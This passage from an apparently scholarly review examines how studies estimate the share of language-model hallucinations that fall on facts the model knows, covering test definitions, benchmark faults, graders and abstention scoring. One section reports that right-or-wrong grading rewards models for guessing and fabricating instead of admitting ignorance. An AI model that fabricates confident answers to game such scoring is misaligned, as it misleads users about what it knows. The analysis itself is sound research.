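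That conclusion is probably too strong for obscure papers. The researchers searched two large public text collections for titles together with first authors and found almost no matches for the least cited papers, though small differences in punctuation can hide a match. A model could also pick the right author list without having been trained on the paper, if other work in its training data links one of the authors to the topic. Accuracy fell when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, but it stayed far above chance. Repeating the test with papers published after the model's training would show how much of the 79% comes from matching names to topics.

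Med-HALT, a common set of medical test questions, sorts errors by the type of task instead. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) uses it. Its reasoning tests include nonsensical questions that the model should spot, and its memory tests cover recall of biomedical facts. A failure on a memory test could mean that the model lacks the fact or that it didn't recall it. Ganesh and colleagues found that models often changed their Med-HALT answers when the format changed, but this doesn't settle the question either. To measure the share of errors that occur on facts the model knows, researchers would have to count wrong answers to questions that the same model answers correctly in most other formats.

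The available tests on law and code cannot yet show how many errors concern facts the model knows. *AA-Omniscience* includes questions on law and software engineering but puts each one to a model only once. *HALoGEN* traced invented software packages to public text but did not check whether the models could name the right package when asked directly. Finding out would require re-asking the questions the models missed.

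## Why the published figures disagree

Estimates of the known-fact share range from below 10% to above 90%. If a study in the table below didn't publish a share, the last column gives the share implied by its results.

| Study | Models | Questions | A fact counts as known if the model | What the study reports | Known-fact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | Three open base models | TriviaQA, Natural Questions | is right in six answers out of six | Error rate on known facts, 4–24% | 4.5–10% with a truthful prompt, 7–27% after false answers |
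| Gekhman and colleagues | One PaLM 2 base model | Wikidata facts | is right at least once in 170 answers | Share of questions in each of four categories | 36–54% |
| *Inside-Out* | Three small instruction-tuned models | Four kinds of Wikidata fact | is right at least once in 1,000 samples | Accuracy under several ways of choosing an answer | 25–35% |
| *Inside-Out* | The same | The same | has activations from which a probe ranks a right answer first | The same | At least 6–19% |
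| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B | A selection from TriviaQA and SimpleQA | is right under any rewording, instruction or decoding setting | Share of errors, 62–64% | 62–64%, or 63–94% without expressed uncertainty |
| Hu and colleagues | Four families, two settings each | Pairs of similar scientists | passes two yes-or-no probes | Share of errors, 36–80% | 36–80% |
| Calderon and colleagues | 13 models | Facts from Wikipedia | supplies the fact after its source text | Share of facts in each of five profiles | 14–93% without thinking, 13–88% with it |
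| Sok and colleagues | 16 open models | Three quiz and search sets | is right once given the first token | Share of errors corrected, 22–49% | 22–49% |
| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | 16 open models | Five-part questions | gets the short question right | Agreement between short and long answers | 17–40% |
| Goldman and colleagues | Eight models | Facts with an article in one language | is right in that language | Transfer between languages, 17–67% | At least 8–38% |
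| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-4o | Authors of rarely cited papers | picks the right list out of four | Recognition corrected for chance, 79% | About 79% |

Only the two *Inside-Out* rows show the results of different tests on the same errors. Any other two rows differ in their models, questions and test, so the gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these.

### The same 300 errors under four tests

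In a hypothetical case, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. Researchers then use four different tests to check whether the model knows each of the 1,000 facts, so the errors stay the same and only the test changes. The last test gives the model the paragraph that contains the fact, cut off before the answer.

| Test | Wrong answers that pass | Known-fact share | Right answers that pass | Known-fact error rate |
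|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in all of six other samples | 24 | 8% | 560 | 4% |
| Right in most of 30 rewordings | 60 | 20% | 640 | 9% |
| Right in at least one of 30 rewordings | 150 | 50% | 695 | 18% |
| Right when given the source paragraph | 225 | 75% | 690 | 25% |

Four teams could publish 8%, 20%, 50% and 75% for this model without making a mistake. A fifth could publish 4%, the known-fact error rate from the first test. The first team would probably advise the developer to add a search tool, and the fourth would advise work on recall.

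If every error that passes a stricter test also passes the looser ones, the 300 errors divide into five groups. The model knows 24 of the facts firmly, usually gets another 36 right, gets 90 right only occasionally, needs the source text for 75, and never produces the last 75. This breakdown is more useful to the developer than any of the four percentages.

### Choices that raise or lower the share

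Some published percentages are fractions of the known facts and others are fractions of the errors. Bayes' theorem gives the ratio between the two:

known-fact share / known-fact error rate = P(known) / P(error)

The share of errors that fall on known facts is higher than the error rate on known facts whenever the model knows more facts than it gets wrong. In the scientist test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at the high thinking setting knew about 31 facts for each one it got wrong, so an error rate of 2.6% on known facts corresponded to a share of 80%. For Gemma-2-9B on Natural Questions, the ratio was about 0.55, and the share was lower than the error rate. Reading an error rate as a share therefore understates the share for strong models and can overstate it for weak ones.

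A lenient test of what the model knows raises the share. Adding questions can raise or lower it, depending on what they test. If a model has to pass more questions before a fact counts as known, fewer facts qualify and the share falls. The share rises if the extra questions decide whether a known fact was answered correctly, because the model has more chances to miss it. Calderon and colleagues use the second kind of rule, which roughly doubled GPT-5's recall failures compared with direct questions alone.

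Leaving out half-known facts can also raise or lower the share of errors that fall on known facts, depending on how they would otherwise be counted. Suppose that of the 300 errors, 24 pass all six samples, 216 fail all six and 60 fall in between. Dropping the 60 gives a share of 24 out of 240, or 10%. Counting them as unknown gives 8%, and counting them as known gives 28%. Dropping them is less cautious than it looks, because here it gives nearly the same answer as counting them all as unknown.

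Misleading prompts raise the share of hallucinations that occur on facts the model knows. A model already gets nearly all of its unknown facts wrong, so a prompt that causes more errors adds them mainly on known facts. Putting three false answers before the question raised Gemma's share on TriviaQA from 8% to 27%.

Harder and rarer facts usually lower the share of errors that fall on known facts, because the model lacks more of them. Benchmark designers add to this effect when they select for difficulty. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, whose question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. If each model independently had a 99% chance of answering correctly, a question would have about a 4% chance of being kept. At 80%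 the chance would be 59%, and a question that no model ever answered correctly would always be kept. The filter removes most of the securely known facts but keeps many half-known ones. On SimpleQA, a strict test of knowledge should therefore find very few known-fact errors in models like GPT-4, while a lenient test could still find many.

Thinking can lower or raise the share of errors that occur on known facts, depending on when the model does it. Thinking before answering the original question tends to correct more errors on known facts than on unknown ones, which lowers the share. For GPT-5.2 on the Wikipedia facts, it fell from 82% to 72%. Thinking during the knowledge test raises the share because more facts count as known. A study that allows thinking in the test but not in the original answer will therefore report a higher share than one that does the reverse.

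### How abstentions count

Models differ enormously in how often they decline to answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned up SimpleQA, cut it to 1,000 questions and tested 13 models on the result. Two of them show how much the treatment of refusals can matter:

| Model | Right | False answer | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |

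Suppose that half of the false answers from both GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 concern facts the model knows, and that both models decline only on facts they lack. If a study counts refusals as errors, known facts account for 49% of GPT-4.1's errors but only 10% of Claude Opus 4's. The models would appear to have very different problems even though they are equally good at using what they know.

Studies also differ in how they score hedged answers. If a model names the wrong person but adds that it isn't sure, SimpleQA's grader marks the answer incorrect. Kim and colleagues would treat the same reply as expressed uncertainty, but their formal definition requires an explicit refusal or a stated confidence of zero, so a wrong answer given with 10% confidence could still count as a hallucination. Haas and colleagues added a rule that when a reply lists several candidates, the grader judges the one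 the model settles on, or marks the question as not attempted if there isn't one. Without such a rule, a model could name five people and get credit for knowing the answer.

The scoring system can also change how often a model guesses. Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a right answer, none for declining and minus p for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability q of being right gains by answering only if

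q > p / (1 + p)

With a penalty of p = 9 for wrong answers, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. With no penalty, it should always guess. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) repeats the argument by Kalai and colleagues that ordinary right-or-wrong grading has no such penalty, because "I don't know" scores the same as a fabrication. Training a model to do well on such tests encourages it to guess on facts it lacks. This adds ignorance errors and lowers the known-fact share, even if recall stays the same.

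### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

All of these estimates depend on a list of reference answers, and some of those answers are wrong. For SimpleQA, one person wrote each question and a second answered it independently. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched. They then had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions. An automated grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, and the researchers examined each one:

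| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a right answer | 15 |
| The third person answered incompletely | 7 |
| The third person misread or contradicted their own source | 6 |
| The question or reference answer was faulty | 28 |

About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, according to "Measuring short-form factuality in large language models". Some are ambiguous, such as one that asks for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagree, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Others have two right answers, such as the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, which could be 2014 or 2015.

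The true rate may be higher, because this check finds a bad reference answer only when the third person disagrees with it. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so all three people could have copied the same mistake from it.

Haas and colleagues used several models with web search to look for conflicting sources. From a set of 1,218 questions, they removed 101 that were ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers, and another 44 whose sources differed by more than 5% on a number. Together these made up 12% of the set, four times the earlier estimate. Both figures could be right, because Haas and colleagues had already narrowed the set to favour questions that three leading models all got wrong, and faulty questions are much more common among those. If all three models miss the same 40% of questions, including every faulty one, a fault rate of 3% overall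 becomes 7.5% in that group. The search could also pick up disagreements that a single person answering the question wouldn't notice.

The hand checks of WikiProfile show the same concentration. Of the facts that all four strong models failed on, 18% were bad, compared with 6% of those that three failed on. So the better the models that miss a question, the more likely the question is faulty.

Cleaning SimpleQA also showed how many apparent errors such faults can produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0% on the 1,218 questions and 58.4% on the 1,073 that remained, after Haas and colleagues also corrected some reference answers and relaxed the grading of numbers. The model tried to answer nearly every question, so its published score is close to its plain accuracy, which means it made about 560 apparent errors before the cleaning and about 446 after it. About a fifth of its apparent errors therefore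 disappeared, although some of the removed questions may have caught real mistakes.

Neither audit covers TriviaQA or Natural Questions, which many of the studies of small models used. The two sets' fault rates could be higher or lower than SimpleQA's. Wei and colleagues consider both sets too easy for current models, which makes the problem worse because faulty questions cause a larger share of the errors as models answer more of the sound questions correctly.

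### How the faults distort the share

A bad reference answer can make the share too high or too low, depending on what happens when the researchers ask again:

| Fault | What happens on repeated questions | Effect on the known-fact share |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is wrong or outdated and the model is right | The model never matches it | Too low |
| Two answers are right and the reference lists one | The model may match it on some tries | Too high |
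| The grader always rejects a valid synonym | The model seems wrong every time | Too low |
| The grader rejects a right answer by chance | The model seems wrong once and then right | Too high |
| The grader accepts a wrong answer in the knowledge test | A missing fact seems known | Too high |

In the invented case, suppose that 30 of the 1,000 reference answers are wrong and the model never matches any of them. All 30 then look like ignorance errors. Removing them raises the share of errors on known facts from 50% to 56% under the test that requires a correct answer to only one rewording, and from 8% to 9% under the strictest test. The distortion is much larger for a stronger model. If it makes only 60 apparent errors on the same questions, 20 of them on known facts, the share appears to be 33%. But 30 of the 60 come from wrong reference answers, so the real share is 20 out of 30, or 67%.

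Questions with two right answers distort strict estimates the most, because those estimates include few known-fact errors. If 10 of the 24 errors that pass the strictest test are valid alternatives, the share falls from 8% to 5%. Even answers that researchers intended to be false can be arguably correct. The false examples that Simhi and colleagues wrote for their snowballing prompt include a speed of light of 300,000 kilometres per second, which is a common rounding.

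Some researchers try to avoid the problem when they choose their questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions with short, unambiguous answers, excluding any that gave a date range or a choice between two answers. For semantic illusions, they also excluded questions that needed information from after the models' training. Simhi and colleagues dropped questions from Natural Questions that had more than one reference answer. This removes questions whose alternative answers are listed in the dataset, but not those whose alternatives its makers overlooked.

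### Automated graders

Simhi and colleagues counted an answer as right if the reference answer appeared in the first five tokens. A model that always gives a valid synonym fails this test every time, so the fact is classed as unknown. The rule can also count a right answer as an error on a known fact. If a chatty prompt leads the model to open with a few polite words, the answer may come after the fifth token. This is probably uncommon, because each prompt included a worked example with a short answer.

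Graders based on language models handle synonyms better, but they also make mistakes. To find the hard cases, Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's original grader mark each answer ten times at a high temperature, then read the answers whose marks varied most. The grader had trouble with correct answers that contained extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information didn't exist, and partial refusals.

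The biggest change was to the grading of numbers. The old instructions required a match to the last significant figure. One model said that 2,111,532 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader marked this wrong because the reference was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues now give an accepted range for each number. Small counts must still match exactly, but medium-sized quantities have a margin of about 1% and very large ones about 5%. The change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points, or about 20 answers. It also makes a guess more likely to be marked correct, since any figure from about 2.0 to 2.2 million visitors is now accepted.

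Even a good grader's mistakes can make up a large part of a small known-fact share. In SimpleQA's check by a third person, the grader rejected 15 of the 959 right answers, or 1.6%. At that rate, it would reject about 11 of the roughly 700 right answers in the invented case. If these rejections happened at random, most of the 11 would pass all six further samples and look like errors on firmly known facts, and they could account for nearly half of the 24. Wei and colleagues also read 300 graded replies from models and disagreed with the grader on two, so the rate for model answers may be lower.

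Wrong answers that a grader accepts matter more under lenient tests of whether a model knows a fact. Suppose a grader accepts 0.5% of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one such mistake in 30 rewordings is 14%, so 21 of the 150 errors that no rewording corrected would look like errors on known facts. The apparent share of errors on known facts would rise from 50% to 57%. In practice, a model often repeats the same wrong answer and a grader tends to mark it the same way each time, so the real effect should be smaller.

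Researchers can correct for all of these faults by reading a sample of errors from each group. If K errors seem to concern known facts and U seem to concern unknown ones, and the sample shows that fractions a and b of them aren't really errors, then

corrected share = K(1 − a) / [K(1 − a) + U(1 − b)]

With K = 24, U = 276, a = 25% and b = 10%, the share falls from 8.0% to 6.8%. Each group needs its own sample, because a single average fault rate would cancel out of the formula and leave the share unchanged. This correction covers only false errors. Finding facts that passed the knowledge test because of a grading mistake requires checking the answers given in that test.

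### Questions the model saw in training

Public benchmark questions and answers can end up in a model's training text, so the model may memorise the answer to one exact wording without being able to use the fact elsewhere. Some studies start with questions the model answers correctly, then change the prompt. Memorised facts will seem known in these studies, but the model will often miss them under the new prompt, which raises the known-fact error rate. Other studies start with the model's wrong answers, which don't include the memorised questions. Many of those questions would otherwise have been ignorance errors, so the share of errors that involve known facts rises too.

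Writing new questions about old facts, as Calderon and colleagues did for their Wikipedia test, avoids most of this problem. The facts need to be old because the model would know few new ones.

Restrictions on a source page are also poor evidence that a model's error comes from never having seen the fact. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because publishers of their source pages had used the web's standard opt-out file to restrict how AI developers use the content. Judging from the scores before and after the removal, Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered about 53% of the removed questions correctly, against 55% of those that stayed. Other pages probably carry most of the same facts, or the developer may have collected the source pages before they were restricted.

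### Producing a fact once or reliably

Researchers disagree about what it means to know a fact, so the estimates would differ even with perfect reference answers. Kim and colleagues count a fact as known if the model gives a right answer to at least one wording of the question, because rewording adds no information and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so whatever produced the right answer must already have been in the model.

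Everyday ideas about memory support this view. Someone who can't think of an actor's name at dinner and remembers it on the way home knew it all along. Calderon and colleagues compare recall failures to this tip-of-the-tongue state. They also mention that people can often tell they would recognise an answer they can't recall, much as models pick out answers they fail to produce. They don't claim that models remember the way people do.

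The main objection to the lenient view is that only someone who already has the researcher's list of answers can pick out the right one. The model that answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once gave no sign that it preferred Blaenavon, the correct answer. Philosophers generally don't count a lucky true belief as knowledge, such as when someone reads the right time off a stopped clock. The lenient view also has no natural limit on the number of tries. When a model samples from its full set of probabilities, every short answer has some chance of appearing, so with enough tries the model would count as knowing nearly everything.

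Calderon and colleagues require right answers to all four plain questions because, in their view, knowledge should hold when a question's wording or direction changes. This requirement rules out most lucky guesses and is closer to what users need, since they ask once and don't know which wording works.

However, if knowing a fact literally means answering correctly no matter how the question is asked, a single wrong answer proves that the model didn't know it, and the known-fact share is zero by definition. A study can find errors on known facts only by using a weaker test of knowledge. Simhi and colleagues require reliable answers under one prompt and look for errors under another. The share calculated from Calderon and colleagues' data depends on whether the model has encoded the fact, which is a much weaker condition than their own definition of knowing it.

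A third possibility is to treat knowledge as a matter of degree. Simhi and colleagues describe a spectrum, from facts with almost no association between question and answer to facts with a strong one, but study only the two ends. Wei and colleagues provide some evidence that the middle is meaningful. They asked several models each SimpleQA question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer came up with how often it was right. More frequent answers were more accurate for every model, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the two rates were roughly equal. Because the test looked only at each model's most common answer, it did not cover right answers that rarely appear.

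On this view, a study doesn't have to choose a single cut-off. It can report

S(t) = errors on questions with a success rate of at least t in the knowledge test / all errors

for the whole range of t. In the invented case, S is 50% when one right rewording in 30 is enough, and 20% when most must be right. The curve still can't separate a fact that the model recalls 10% of the time from a date that it guesses within the right decade. That takes a control for lucky hits.

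Şenol and colleagues classify facts as unavailable to a model by the rules of their benchmark, without testing whether the model knows them. Their 3,000 questions concern invented things, events after the model's training, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. They acknowledge that for the obscure facts, "unavailable" means only that the model is unlikely to produce them. They take honesty to mean claiming only as much as one has grounds for, an idea from epistemic virtue theory (a branch of philosophy that studies good and bad habits of thought). They record whether the model declines, hedges, or gives a right or wrong answer without qualification.

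By this standard, a confident answer to a question the model gets right once in 30 tries is about as unjustified as a pure invention. The standard is sensible for judging whether the model should have answered at all. The two camps are largely answering different questions. The lenient definition is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix, provided the study controls for guessing, while the reliable definition is better for deciding how far users can depend on a model.

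### What an estimate has to report

To be comparable with others, an estimate of the known-fact share needs at least the following:

- **The two sets of conditions.** These are the prompt, decoding and thinking settings for the original answers, and the same details for the knowledge test.
- **The source of the questions.** This includes any filter for difficulty and the models whose answers the filter used.
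- **The counts behind the percentage.** Readers need the right answers, false answers and abstentions for known, unknown and half-known facts separately. Both the share and the error rate then follow.
- **The number of tries and the success rates.** "At least one right answer" means little without the number of attempts.
- **An estimate of lucky hits.** It should come from questions of the same type that the model can't know.
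- **A check by hand.** Someone has to read a sample of the apparent known-fact errors and a separate sample of the ignorance errors.
- **The margin of error.** With 24 known-fact errors out of 300, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 12%, before any doubts about the reference answers.

Releasing every answer to every question, with its grade, would cover most of this list. Other researchers could then apply their own test of knowledge to the same errors, as in the invented case, and see how much of the disagreement remained.
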